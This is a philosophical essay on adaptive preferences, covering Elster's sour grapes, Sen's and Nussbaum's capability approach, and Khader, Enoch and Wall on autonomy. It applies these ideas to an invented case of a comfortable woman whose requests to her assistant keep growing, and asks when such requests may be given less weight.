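# Adaptive preferences formed under comfort: when may a request for more help be discounted?

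## What adaptive preferences are, and why comfort raises a new question

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person holds for an option because it is available and others are not, or seem not to be. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who explained it with La Fontaine's fable of the fox and the grapes. A fox, nearly dead of hunger, sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis and cannot reach them. He decides that they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

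For the fox's own peace of mind, he probably did. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), was worried about other people using the fox's opinion of the grapes to decide who should have them. Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how much welfare it produces, and many measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, nobody loses anything if the owner keeps the fox out of the vineyard, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was already sure he would never get them. His preference cannot justify the exclusion that produced it. An earlier version of the relevant chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), raises the same problem for every variety of utilitarianism, including those that judge rules rather than single acts and those that average welfare rather than adding it up.

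Elster defined adaptive preferences narrowly. *Women and Human Development* (2000), by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, explains that on his account the person must first have wanted the thing, then found it out of reach, then stopped wanting it through a process she neither controlled nor noticed. Elster excluded changes that come from learning, deliberate work on one's own character, or manipulation by somebody else. He also proposed a test: if a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the want.

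### Satisfied and badly off

The economist Amartya Sen discussed the same weakness of satisfaction as a measure, using poor and disabled people as examples instead of the fox. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined a disabled man who is no less happy than his neighbours. Perhaps he is cheerful by nature, or he expects little and is delighted whenever he sees a rainbow. If a government gives help according to how unhappy people are, it will overlook this man's needs, even though his happiness does not make him less disabled.

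In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) made the argument separately for happiness and for desire. On happiness, he described someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Sen could not believe that such a person is doing well just because he is satisfied. Being happy with a life is different from valuing it, and a person can learn to be happy without something she still values.

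Desire seems to be better evidence, since people tend to desire what they value. Sen accepted it as evidence in some contexts, but he objected to using the strength of a desire to measure value, especially when comparing people in different circumstances. People who are used to defeat "come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people readily want. A poor woman who does not ask for something may value it as much as anyone but have no hope of getting it.

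Nussbaum retells one of Sen's favourite examples, a survey of people living near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health found that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tended to have worse health and nutrition than most people. Nussbaum relies on how widows generally fared and mentions no medical examination of the women surveyed, so the figures cannot show how far any one widow misjudged her own health. But they make it hard to believe that self-reports reflected health equally well in both groups.

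Nussbaum's own cases come from conversations in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot, and it had not occurred to her that her husband was violating her rights. She later left him and came to spend much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest, and according to Nussbaum she did not think her situation was bad either, but saw it as the way things were.

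Jayamma had adapted more deeply than Vasanti, who already knew that her situation was bad and only had to see that she was entitled to better, while Jayamma had to see both. Nussbaum found the same two steps among malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water and who did not think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme taught them otherwise, they began to wash more often, keep flies off their food and demand water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Their discontent rose as their lives improved, so anyone judging the change by satisfaction would have to count at least part of it as a loss.

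### Capabilities, and why satisfaction does not settle the matter

Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach measures how well people live by what they can actually do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, being healthy or taking part in public life. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen used an example of two poor people to show why money is not an adequate measure either. One has a higher income and eats more than the other, but a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease leave him more undernourished, so his standard of living is lower.

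Nussbaum added a list of central capabilities and a threshold for each, which is the level that justice guarantees to everyone. If Jayamma is below a threshold, she has a claim to be above it, whether or not she has ever felt the lack.

Nussbaum argued that people's desires are unreliable but should still count for something, because human beings are "active and striving" and the fact that they reach for a thing deserves some respect. This puts her between two positions, which she calls subjective welfarism and platonism. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equal for political purposes and adds them up. Under it, a critic of the brick kiln has no grounds to object, since Jayamma had accepted her wages. Platonism treats people's desires as irrelevant to what is good for them. It therefore gives no weight to the fact, which Nussbaum thought important, that the women in Andhra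 Pradesh were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

Nussbaum also limited this discounting to the choice of basic political principles, the sort that a constitution guarantees. When citizens decide what to guarantee, a habitual preference for going without some central capability does not count. The goal is capability, not functioning, so once the guarantee exists, people may choose not to use it, even for mistaken reasons, as long as they harm nobody else. One woman she discusses, Hamida Khala in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil and in some respects wished to return to it, but fiercely opposed a campaign to make veiling compulsory.

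Because of this restraint, when Nussbaum discounts Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay, Jayamma gains an option that she is free to refuse.

### Adjusting to circumstances is ordinary

A preference is not faulty just because it is adaptive. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, defines an adaptive preference by its cause, much as the opening definition does: the person came to favour an option because it was open to her and the alternative was not. One of his examples is a lesbian woman in Britain in 2012, two years before she could legally marry, who comes to prefer staying unmarried. Another, taken from the philosopher David Enoch, is a teenager who most wants to be a great composer, learns that she lacks the talent but has a gift for philosophy, and ends up preferring philosophy. Both preferences are adaptive, but hardly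 anyone would want to change the teenager's.

Nussbaum makes the point against Elster with everyday examples. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it. She herself gave up a childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and short adults mostly stop hoping for careers in basketball. Like the fox, all of these people stopped wanting what they could not have, and urging them to want it again would be an odd way to help them. Terlazzo (2014) observes in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that simple adjustment to limits is the one thing Nussbaum explicitly rules out as the mark of a bad preference. Nussbaum thinks that distinguishing these cases from the brick kiln requires a theory of what people have a right to expect. Enoch's answer is that a preference is not fully a person's own if injustice towards that person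 shaped it.

Almost everybody's preferences have formed around what was available to them. Pettigrew points out that this includes the most privileged. If every adaptive preference cancelled the usual presumption against interfering with people, that presumption would offer very little protection to anyone. Some line is therefore needed between the adaptive preferences that cancel it and those that don't.

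He also distinguishes changing a preference from weighing costs. A gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality might judge that a relationship with a woman, together with his place in the community, is better than a relationship with a man and expulsion. He is then weighing costs, and his preference between the relationships themselves has not changed. His preference becomes adaptive only if he comes to prefer the relationship with a woman whatever happens to his place in the community. Observers often can't tell whether someone wants something new or is making the best of the options available.

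It also doesn't follow that an adaptive preference must be bad for the person who has it. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that whether it is bad can depend on whether we ask before or after an experience that transforms what the person cares about. After the change, what she now prefers may really be better for her, as she now is, than the alternative she has lost interest in. Before the change, a different experience might have been better for her to undergo. Terlazzo defends both claims on all the most widely held theories of well-being.

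### A case of comfort

Almost all of the cases so far involve people who ask for too little. The following invented example involves a person who asks for more and more.

Ada has money, good health, plenty of time and a pleasant house. She also has an assistant, which may be a person or an AI system, and its help costs her almost nothing. She used to do most things for herself. First she asks the assistant to cook. The meals are better than her own, and she stops cooking. Some months later she asks it to write her official letters, and later her letters to friends. After that she asks it to choose her pursuits, such as what to read, which language to study and whether to take up the cello again. Then she quarrels with her sister, and she asks the assistant to work out what her sister wants, decide what Ada should concede, and write the apology. Nobody has pushed her into any of this. If a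 friend asks whether she is happy with the arrangement, she says she is and would like more of it.

Each request could be sensible on its own. Plenty of people dislike cooking, and go-betweens have ended many family quarrels. People who feel uneasy are responding to the sequence, and they suspect that Ada would never have thought of the later requests without the earlier ones.

Ada's wishes are preferences formed under comfort, shaped by abundance, ease and having things done for her. It is less clear whether they are also adaptive. If she still enjoys cooking but has decided that she values her evenings more, she has made a trade-off, like the gay man who keeps his place in the community. If she has come to prefer being cooked for because cooking no longer strikes her as something she could do, her preference fits the definition. But strictly speaking she is still free to cook or not, so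 she would pass Elster's test. That may mean either that nothing is wrong or that the test was designed for a different problem.

The capability theorists developed their argument for deprived people, not for someone like her. Sen contrasted the small desires of the deprived with the "confident and demanding desires of the better placed", but for his purpose he did not need to ask where that confidence came from. Nussbaum comes closer in a single remark after the figures on widows, where she writes that privileged people get used to pampering and may be unusually discontented when whoever pampered them is no longer around. That is a good reason to distrust complaint as a measure of well-being among both the privileged and the deprived. Nussbaum does not pursue whether pampered people's wants are also bad for them.

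One of Nussbaum's arguments for her list also gives an awkward result when applied to comfort. She takes it as a good sign that women who learn to read do not wish to unlearn it, and that people who have gained health or political liberty do not want to go back. People often don't want to give up comforts either, and few who own a washing machine ask to return to washing by hand. If refusal to go back were enough to justify a preference, Ada's would easily be justified. Nussbaum does not say it is enough, and relies mainly on independent arguments for the items on her list, so anyone who wants to criticise Ada's requests will need independent arguments as well.

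The largest difference is that discounting Jayamma's low expectations means offering her something she did not ask for, while discounting Ada's high ones would usually mean withholding something she did ask for, which is harder to reconcile with respect for her. Terlazzo warns in an earlier article that a theorist who wrongly dismisses a preference as adaptive risks also dismissing the person's capacity as a moral agent. Both cases carry that risk, but Jayamma can at least decline the offer.

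### What "discounting" could mean

To discount a request is to give it less weight than an ordinary request. People who say that Ada's requests should be discounted may mean any of several things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

They may doubt how well her request shows what is good for her. Normally, a person's request for something is a fair sign that it will do her good, since she knows her own life best. Sen's argument weakens this sign but does not remove it. Ada's wish to have her pursuits chosen for her might reflect a habit of not choosing, in which case it is little evidence of whether she would enjoy the cello. This doubt is about information, so more information could remove it, for instance if she took up the cello for a month and still wanted the assistant to decide.

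They may instead mean that her request is a weaker claim on resources. Sen's 1979 lecture gives the example of people who have "to be deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach the contentment that others get from a sandwich and beer. A government that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give them more money. John Rawls, the political philosopher, would not, because he measured advantage by goods such as income and liberty and held people responsible for their own ends. Sen also drew on T. M. Scanlon's contrast between how urgent a need is and how strongly a person feels about it. None of this implies that caviar is bad for anyone or that the person who loves it is confused. Similarly, if the assistant's time were scarce and a neighbour needed help getting out of bed, Ada's letters could wait, even if her wish to have them written was entirely sound. But her help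 uses so few resources that this is a weak reason to discount her request.

A different doubt, which Pettigrew separates from the question of well-being, concerns Ada's consent. We normally leave people alone when they act on their own preferences and do nothing immoral, and we normally treat their permission as valid. Both habits come into question if a preference has what philosophers call an autonomy deficit, meaning that it is not fully the person's own. This matters in Ada's quarrel because the assistant would be apologising in her name. If the apology works and the sisters become closer than they have been for years, her request was good evidence of what was good for her, but she may still never have properly authorised the apology.

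Finally, they may mean that the assistant should refuse. Refusing would override Ada, meaning it would go against what she asks. The other three meanings are judgements about her request, which the assistant could hold and still do as she asks. In the same way, a host may doubt that a third glass of wine will do his guest any good and still pour it. Limiting or overruling a person's choice for her own good is paternalism, and it needs its own justification even when the doubts about the request are well founded. The assistant could also act on its doubts in milder ways, such as asking Ada what she wants to say to her sister before writing anything, or cooking and mentioning that the cello is in the hall.

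In a case like Ada's, it is tempting to move from doubting a request to refusing it, because the assistant has what she wants and can simply withhold it. But comfort has shaped nearly everything that comfortable people want, so a helper who may refuse whenever he thinks comfort has shaped a request could refuse nearly anything. If he may never give a request less weight, though, he will go on doing more for Ada for as long as she asks. The question is whether a preference's having formed under comfort can ever justify giving a request for more help less weight, and if so in which of these senses, without giving the helper unlimited authority over the person who made it.

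## The case that comfort distorts preferences as deprivation does

Jayamma accepted unequal pay at the brick kiln because nothing in her life had given her reason to expect better. Ada has had every reason to expect better, and has mostly got it. Anyone who wants to discount her requests on the same grounds has to explain how two people in such different positions could have the same problem. The argument goes like this:

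1. People who stop practising something valuable can lose the ability to enjoy it, and then they stop wanting it.
2. A comfortable life can cause this loss, as a deprived one can.
3. Deprived people's preferences are poor evidence of what is good for them because those preferences leave them without something valuable. Neither hardship nor injustice has to be part of the explanation.
4. Abundance makes some valuable options unavailable.
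5. So if a person wants more help because abundance has removed such an option and she has lost interest in it, her request is poor evidence of what is good for her.

The conclusion is only about evidence. Philosophers and economists have long defended the claims about lost abilities and comfort. The claim that abundance removes options has had much less attention, and the argument fails without that claim.

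### Losing the ability to enjoy something

John Stuart Mill described this loss in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He had claimed that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we find out which by asking people who know both. But many people who are enthusiastic about noble things when young sink into indolence and selfishness as they get older. This is a difficulty for his test, because they have known both kinds of pleasure and seem to have chosen the lower.

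In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that people who lose their youthful enthusiasm for noble things and sink into indolence and selfishness do not voluntarily choose lower pleasures over higher ones. He believed they had already become incapable of the higher pleasures before they gave themselves up to the lower. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" in most people, which can die from neglect as well as from hostile influences. In most young people, he thought, it dies quickly if their work and company give it no exercise. They then turn to inferior pleasures because they can get no others or can no longer enjoy any others.

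Unlike the fox, who could not reach the grapes, Ada can play her cello whenever she likes, but after years without playing she may not enjoy it much, at least at first. If so, her lack of interest is poor evidence of how much she would enjoy it if she took it up again properly.

Mill counted only the verdicts of people who are still equally able to enjoy both pleasures, and he doubted that any such person had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". On this view, anyone who seems to be a counterexample must have lost the ability. But if the only sign that Ada has lost her capacity for music is that she would rather not play, the reasoning is circular. A critic needs separate evidence, such as her trying the pieces she used to love and finding that she no longer enjoys them. Mill gave no such evidence and stated the claim as his belief.

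Mill also didn't blame comfort. He thought people lost their intellectual tastes because they had no time or opportunity to indulge them, which describes a kiln worker better than it describes Ada. He thought fortunate people who found little to enjoy in life did so mainly because they cared about nobody but themselves, and secondly because they lacked mental cultivation. His account therefore supports the idea that disuse destroys a capacity, but the claim that comfort leads to disuse needs separate support.

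### How comfort could cause the loss

In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democratic nations would come under a mild government that had this effect. It would work willingly for its citizens' happiness, provided that it alone decided what their happiness was. It would supply their needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their main concerns, until all that remained was to spare them the work of thinking and "all the trouble of living". Parents do much of this for children to prepare them for adult life, but this government would keep its citizens in permanent childhood.

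Tocqueville's remarks on small matters fit Ada best. He was inclined to think that people need freedom more in small matters than in great ones, because small matters come up every day. People who constantly give way in them lose the habit of using their will. He expected such people eventually to become unfit even to choose their rulers, because occasional elections would give their judgement too little exercise. Ada's assistant first took care of dinner and eventually of an apology to her sister. If Tocqueville was right, people form the habit of giving way in matters like dinner, even though it hardly matters who cooks.

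He was predicting, though, and he said himself that history offered no earlier example. The power he described also restrains people from acting, and he objected most to extorted obedience. Nobody extorts anything from Ada, who could dismiss her assistant this afternoon. But the citizens he described elect their guardians and console themselves with having chosen them, and he did not expect this to save their faculties. If faculties weaken through disuse, they will weaken even when people agree to the arrangement.

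In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), the economist Tibor Scitovsky explained how comfort could have a similar effect without any ruler. *Capabilities for the Miserable; Happiness for the Satisfied* (Edwards and Pellé, 2011) sets out his reasoning. Economists assumed that a sensible consumer leaves every want slightly unsatisfied, so that an extra dollar would bring the same satisfaction wherever he spent it. Scitovsky had read experimental psychologists who found that people and animals instead satisfy most needs one at a time, and completely. A man who can't afford to heat his whole house is more likely to make part of it properly warm than to keep all of it chilly.

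Scitovsky equated complete satisfaction with comfort, and held that complete comfort contains neither pain nor pleasure. Satisfying a want is pleasant, but the pleasure ends once the want is satisfied. Affluent people are fully satisfied more often and in more areas of life, so they get less of this pleasure. Comfort is restful at first, then becomes boring and eventually disturbing.

Most of their pleasure then has to come from stimulation, and novelty is an important source of it. But people enjoy novelty only in moderation and only when mixed with something familiar, so they have to learn something first. A listener who knows a few string quartets will get more from a new one than a listener who knows none. Scitovsky called this "skilled consumption". Sitting in a warm room takes no skill, so people without the skills for anything more stimulating tend to stay there. Becchetti and Lubicz,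 in *Scitovsky Was Right…and There Is More*, add a feedback loop in which comfort goods can create dependence, which weakens the skills people need for stimulating goods.

Scitovsky's comparison only partly supports the idea that comfort is to blame. He found that Americans consumed less stimulation, variety and novelty than people in affluent European countries. Since the Europeans were affluent too, affluence alone cannot explain the difference. Scitovsky pointed to culture and schooling, and complained that American education trained people for production and no longer for enjoying life. On his account, a well-educated Ada might live in great comfort for decades and still play the cello. Finding out whether being helped changes what people want would require comparing people who get help with similar people who don't.

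Edwards and Pellé compare Scitovsky with Sen. Both started out in conventional welfare economics and became critics of it, but Sen turned to capabilities while Scitovsky continued to focus on how people feel. He complained that affluent consumers enjoyed their lives less than they could. His theory therefore gives grounds for criticizing Ada's choices only if she is bored or would enjoy herself more with other habits. A critic who thinks she is missing something even when she enjoys life as much as she ever could needs a standard that doesn't depend on how she feels.

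### Judging a preference by what it is for

The capability approach offers such a standard, since it judges a preference partly by what the preference is for. A theory like this extends easily to comfortable people, because a rich person can want the same thing as a poor person.

Terlazzo finds the purest version in Nussbaum's early work. In 1992 Nussbaum described the central capabilities as features that make a life human at all, which is a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people whatever they prefer. Nussbaum did not yet use the term "adaptive preference", but Terlazzo infers that she would have meant a preference that fails to recognise the value of a central capability. Nussbaum's examples all involved deprivation and injustice, but nothing she wrote in that period required either. By this definition, a millionaire who sees no value in other people's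 company has an adaptive preference just as Jayamma does.

By the late 1990s Nussbaum had changed her justification for the list, presenting it as something that citizens with very different ideas of a good life could all endorse for political purposes. Terlazzo would expect this justification to come with a narrower definition, under which a preference is adaptive only if the person fails to want something on the list and formed that attitude without having the capability for it. Ada grew up with all the usual opportunities, so this definition would not apply to her.

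But Terlazzo argues that the perfectionism returns through what Nussbaum calls internal capability, the developed state that allows a person to use an opportunity. A child in a library lacks the capability to read until somebody teaches her. Terlazzo applies the idea to a harder case, the capability to show concern for other people. A man whose parents raised him to think only of his own interests might have the usual inborn capacities and plenty of people around him, but see no value in caring about them. Terlazzo thinks that he is, in a meaningful sense, unable to care. If she is right, valuing a thing is part of being capable of it, and a wealthy upbringing could leave someone without a capability as easily as a poor one.

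This supports the case against Ada, but it has an unacceptable consequence. If people must value each item on the list to count as capable of it, nobody can knowingly decide that an item is worthless, because the decision itself would show that they lacked the capability. Terlazzo presents this consequence as a fault in Nussbaum's theory.

Terlazzo also raises a problem of unequal treatment. Suppose a girl's family and community expect her to go to school, but she grows up believing that it is wrong for women to attend. Another woman, who never had the chance to go, holds the same belief and keeps it after having every opportunity to reconsider and thinking hard about it. Nussbaum does not say whether the first woman's belief is adaptive. If it isn't, because she always had the option, then she remains an authority on her own good and the second woman does not. Terlazzo says that treating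 the second woman this way adds insult to injury.

Someone who wants to extend the critique can argue that if we distrust a poor woman's wish to leave the important decisions in her life to others, it seems odd to trust the same wish in Ada because she is rich. Terlazzo concludes instead that neither woman's considered view should lose its authority because of its content alone. She thinks a state fails to respect its citizens if it declares their deepest convictions mistaken, even when it leaves them free to act on those convictions. But she accepts that individuals may think each other wrong about what is good, so a friend who thinks Ada should play the cello doesn't wrong her in this way. It is less clear whether an assistant that gives the same opinion to millions of people wrongs them.

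### Whether Ada falls below a basic level

The philosopher Serene Khader uses a more modest standard than a full list of human goods in her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. Her definition of an inappropriately adaptive preference, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, has three parts. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

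Khader keeps the idea of flourishing minimal and deliberately vague, and leaves the details to discussion with the people concerned. She rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational and unconscious, and she avoids saying that bad conditions cause them, because she does not want to portray the people who hold them as mere victims. She writes about poor and oppressed women, but poverty is not part of her definition, so comfortable conditions would count if they were bad for basic flourishing.

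Ada's first few requests fall well short of this, since people can flourish without cooking or drafting their own official letters. Having someone else choose her pursuits is more serious, because Nussbaum gives a special place to practical reason, the ability to form an idea of the good and to think critically about how to plan one's life. An assistant that picks Ada's next novel doesn't harm this ability. But if Ada could no longer say what she would do with a free year, or tell whether the assistant's plan for it suited her, she would have lost something basic. The same is true of her quarrel with her sister. Plenty of people use a go-between once, but someone who can't work out what her own sister feels without one is badly off, even if the letters turn out well.

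Ada has not reached either point. She still has opinions about her life, and she understands her sister well enough to know that an apology is due. On Khader's definition, her present requests therefore keep their full weight. A critic can say at most that she may be heading towards a condition in which some of her requests would lose that weight. That prediction needs evidence, since people can have a lot of help for a long time without getting any worse at living.

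Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also describes Khader's warning against confusing difference with deprivation, which happens when an outsider fails to recognise an unfamiliar way of life as a way of flourishing. Khader was thinking of people who intervene in other cultures, but somebody who grew up doing chores could easily make the same mistake about somebody who never did any.

### The fox who eats grapes he does not like

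In her University of Iowa honours thesis, *Universalizing Adaptive Preferences*, Zupancic (2021) argues that privileged people have adaptive preferences. Her main reason is respect for the oppressed. Theorists who find such preferences only among oppressed people suggest that surroundings shape no one else's choices. Zupancic thinks that everyone forms preferences against the background of a "social imaginary", a shared stock of images and scripts that makes some actions easy to picture and others hard.

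She illustrates this by reversing the fable. Her fox has tried grapes and knows he isn't fond of them, but they are within easy reach, so he eats them.

Like Ada, this fox takes what is at hand, but his tastes have not changed. He still doesn't like grapes, and so far he has only done what was convenient. He would be more like Ada as her critics imagine her if he had eaten grapes for so many years that he could no longer hunt, and then said that hunting had never appealed to him.

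Zupancic revises Khader's definition so that a disadvantaged person's adaptive preferences tend to be bad for that person's own flourishing, while a privileged person's tend to be bad for the flourishing of the disadvantaged. She notes that she is not claiming that oppression harms the oppressor. One of her examples is a friend who joined a university sorority, made a useful connection through it, and began to criticise the system's inequities only after leaving. Another is her own habit of buying clothes from companies she knows do not require ethical working conditions.

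These examples give us a reason to discount what privileged people want when satisfying them burdens others. If Ada's assistant is a badly paid person who writes her letters at midnight, Zupancic's argument applies to Ada. If the help burdens nobody, the argument hardly applies. It doesn't show in either case that Ada is wrong about her own good. Zupancic also leaves open whether all preferences are adaptive, and her definition is so wide that an assistant could not use it alone to decide which of Ada's requests to discount.

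### What abundance takes away

So far, a defender of Ada can reply that she has more options than most people and has picked an easy one. The reply is strong because an adaptive preference depends on other options being missing or seeming to be. If abundance only adds options, Ada's preferences are not adaptive, and her critics are only saying that she has chosen badly.

Anyone who argues that comfort distorts preferences as deprivation does needs to name something that abundance takes away. Cooking is a poor example, because a comfortable person who has stopped cooking can start again tomorrow. The pleasure of satisfying a want, which Scitovsky says comfort takes away, is a better example, but she can get some of it back by skipping lunch. If she has stopped playing the cello, her skill fades and becomes harder to recover each year, though with determination she could still recover a good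 deal of it.

Being needed is a more promising example, because it depends on other people. Suppose that Ada's sister, friends and neighbours all have assistants as good as hers. When her sister is ill, Ada can still bring soup, but her sister won't need it, because she already has soup that is probably better. And if her sister assumes that the assistant writes all of Ada's letters, Ada can no longer send one that her sister will believe she wrote herself. Ada can't restore either option by deciding to do more for herself. If she then loses interest in looking after people and says she would rather they looked after her, her preference has the same history as the fox's, because she lost the desire after she lost the option.

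This also explains why her request would be poor evidence. The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* summarises a 1996 debate about *The Joyless Economy* in the journal *Critical Review*. Two contributors noted that Scitovsky's view had paternalistic implications. Sen disagreed, replying that people who neglect stimulation have not examined the alternatives and concluded that they want comfort, and that if they had, it would be harder to press stimulation on them for their own good. By the same reasoning, Ada's request would deserve more weight if she had recently spent time with people relying on her and still preferred her present life. But if nobody needs to rely on her, she can't make the comparison.

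Tocqueville came close to this point when he wrote that the guardian power makes people's free agency "less useful and less frequent". Using it less often leads to the decay that Mill described. Its becoming less useful is a separate loss, because a person's efforts may matter less to others even while her abilities are intact. Scitovsky also came close. In the 1996 debate he admitted that his book had neglected the poor, who he thought suffered from boredom as the idle rich do, but chronically and with much worse consequences. He suggested that work is the main antidote to boredom for most people and one of our deepest needs. Someone else usually wants the result of a person's work, but Scitovsky did not say that this is why people need it. Neither writer gives evidence that people who are no longer needed stop wanting to be needed.

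The value of being needed also has limits. Jayamma's family needed her constantly, and that was much of what was wrong with her life. For many people, relief from other people's needs is one of the best things about having money. A defender of the argument would have to say that the valuable option is being needed by people one cares about, while being free to refuse. Abundance may not remove that option entirely, because people often need a particular person. A grieving friend may want Ada herself to come round, and no assistant can take her place.

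It is also unclear whether anyone could owe Ada this option. The kiln could have paid Jayamma fairly without leaving anybody else in need, but Ada can be needed only if someone else lacks something. It would be monstrous to leave a neighbour unable to get out of bed so that Ada could have the satisfaction of helping him.

Refusing her requests would not bring the option back either. If the assistant stopped cooking, Ada would have to make her own dinner, but nobody would need her more than before.

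## The case that the critique applies only to deprivation and injustice

Jayamma could not get fair pay at the kiln, whatever she did. Ada can cook, write and visit her sister whenever she likes, and she can dismiss her assistant. Ada's defenders think this difference is enough to show that the critique doesn't apply to her. They can say that she has too many options for her preferences to be adaptive, that nobody has wronged her, and that correcting her would mean taking something away. These objections are separate, so a critic has to answer each one.

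### Whether abundance leaves Ada short of options

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tightens the definition of an adaptive preference by asking which alternatives the person prefers the available option to. Suppose his musical teenager wanted most of all to compose, then to do philosophy, and least of all to practise law. When she learns that she will never be a great composer, she chooses philosophy over law. That preference isn't adaptive, because she always ranked philosophy above law. It becomes adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

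By this standard most of Ada's requests are not adaptive, because the alternatives are still available to her. She can still cook, for instance, so a preference not to cook could be adaptive only if she wrongly believed that she couldn't.

Enoch's explanation of what is irrational about adapting doesn't seem to fit Ada either. If somebody offers you a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even, the offer gives you a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Enoch thinks that adaptive preferences often rest on reasons of this kind. The teenager stops preferring music because it hurts to keep wanting it, and she has learned nothing new about how good a life in music would be. Ada has no such pain to escape, because she could cook if she missed it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as subjective well-being that is higher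 than a person's circumstances warrant. Ada is content, but anyone would expect that given her money and health.

A critic might reply that comfortable people have convenient beliefs too. Ada, for example, may find it easier to ask for help with every letter if she believes she was never good with words. If she believes this because it makes asking easier, she has reasoned as badly as the fox. But then her mistake is an ordinary false belief, which a friend could correct by showing her one of her old letters.

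The better reply is that abundance also closes options. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall holds that autonomy makes a person's life go better, but he denies that it simply grows with the number and variety of her options. Some options are trivial, like extra dishes on a menu. Others are enticing, meaning that people tend to take them once they are available, sometimes against what they had wanted on reflection beforehand. Wall's extreme example is the song of the Sirens. He calls an option vital if a person needs it to go on living the life she has chosen. A man who has organised his life around a family farm loses a vital option when market pressures drive family farms out of business, and a wider choice of food in the shops does not replace it.

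The farmer's case does not depend on anyone having wronged him. Wall makes the same point with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit with only trivial choices to make. Even if the man fell in by bad luck, with no coercion or trickery, he cannot lead his life on his own terms.

Enticing options do not help the critic much. Ada's assistant seems enticing, judging by her history with it, but she can still cook for herself. An enticing option may lead her to a choice she regrets without making the preference behind it adaptive. The farmer is a better case for the critic. If he moves to town and years later says he wouldn't go back to the farm even if he could, his preference has the same history as the fox's, and cheaper food helped to cause it. So abundance can remove options as well as add them. The same could be true of Ada if looking after her sister was central to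 the life she had chosen and her sister no longer needs it. But she never organised her life around cooking or official letters, so the farmer's case gives no reason to discount her requests for help with them. Wall also distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it. The farmer has a claim only if his interest is weighty enough to impose duties on other people, and Wall accepts that it may not be.

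Wall offers the critic a different argument, which does not require Ada's preferences to be adaptive. He imagines someone who always gets what she would have chosen but controls none of it, and he suggests that her life lacks something even if it suits her perfectly. He also thinks that living autonomously means continuing to make one's own decisions, not just having once chosen one's way of life. If Ada lets the assistant choose all her pursuits, her life partly resembles that of the person Wall imagines, even if she likes every one of them. On his view this would be a real loss to her, though only one of the things that affect how well her life goes, and she can end it by choosing her next book herself.

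### Enoch's condition

Enoch does not think an adaptive preference must be any less the person's own. He asks how the teenager differs from a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who prefers it that way. The kind of autonomy at stake is living by one's own values, which he distinguishes from having the final say.

One possible answer, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that the trouble lies in conflict among a person's desires. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes acts on a desire he does not endorse. Enoch agrees that such conflict reduces autonomy, but he denies that harmony among desires guarantees autonomy. The hungry woman may approve of her preference, approve of that approval, and have no conflicting desire. Enoch thinks this harmony shows how deep the oppression goes and makes her less autonomous.

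Enoch argues that the woman's preference could be autonomous in a different setting, even though going hungry so that others can overeat is so bad for her that it may seem nobody could autonomously want it. Another woman might do the same thing out of love, in a society where nobody expects it of women. Her choice may not be ideal, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it. He also considers someone who wants something bad until other people use unjust means to make him want something good. His new preference still isn't fully his own, even though there is nothing wrong with what he wants.

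Enoch concludes that the problem lies in the preference's history. Outside influence alone cannot be the problem, since it affects everybody. Some philosophers list particular influences, such as coercion and manipulation, and try to define them without moral judgement. Enoch doubts that they can, and it is not clear that anybody coerced or manipulated the hungry woman. He therefore proposes the openly moral condition that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. Someone who acts on such a preference, without having made it her own, is "more like a pawn in someone else's game" than the author of her life.

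Enoch illustrates this with the fox and the grapes. When the grapes are merely too high, the fox's change of mind may be irrational, but injustice has not made it less his own. Enoch then supposes that the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have had them, but Aesop took them away for the sake of his story. If the fox then comes to prefer going without grapes, that preference is not fully his own.

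Enoch includes the words "in the appropriate way" because of another example. Someone kidnaps a man and holds him for years in a room containing little but a piano. The man comes to love playing, and he still loves it after his release. A serious injustice caused this preference, yet Enoch thinks the preference is autonomous, because the injustice is tangential to how the man came to love the piano. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly which causal routes count, and he relies on us to recognise the odd ones.

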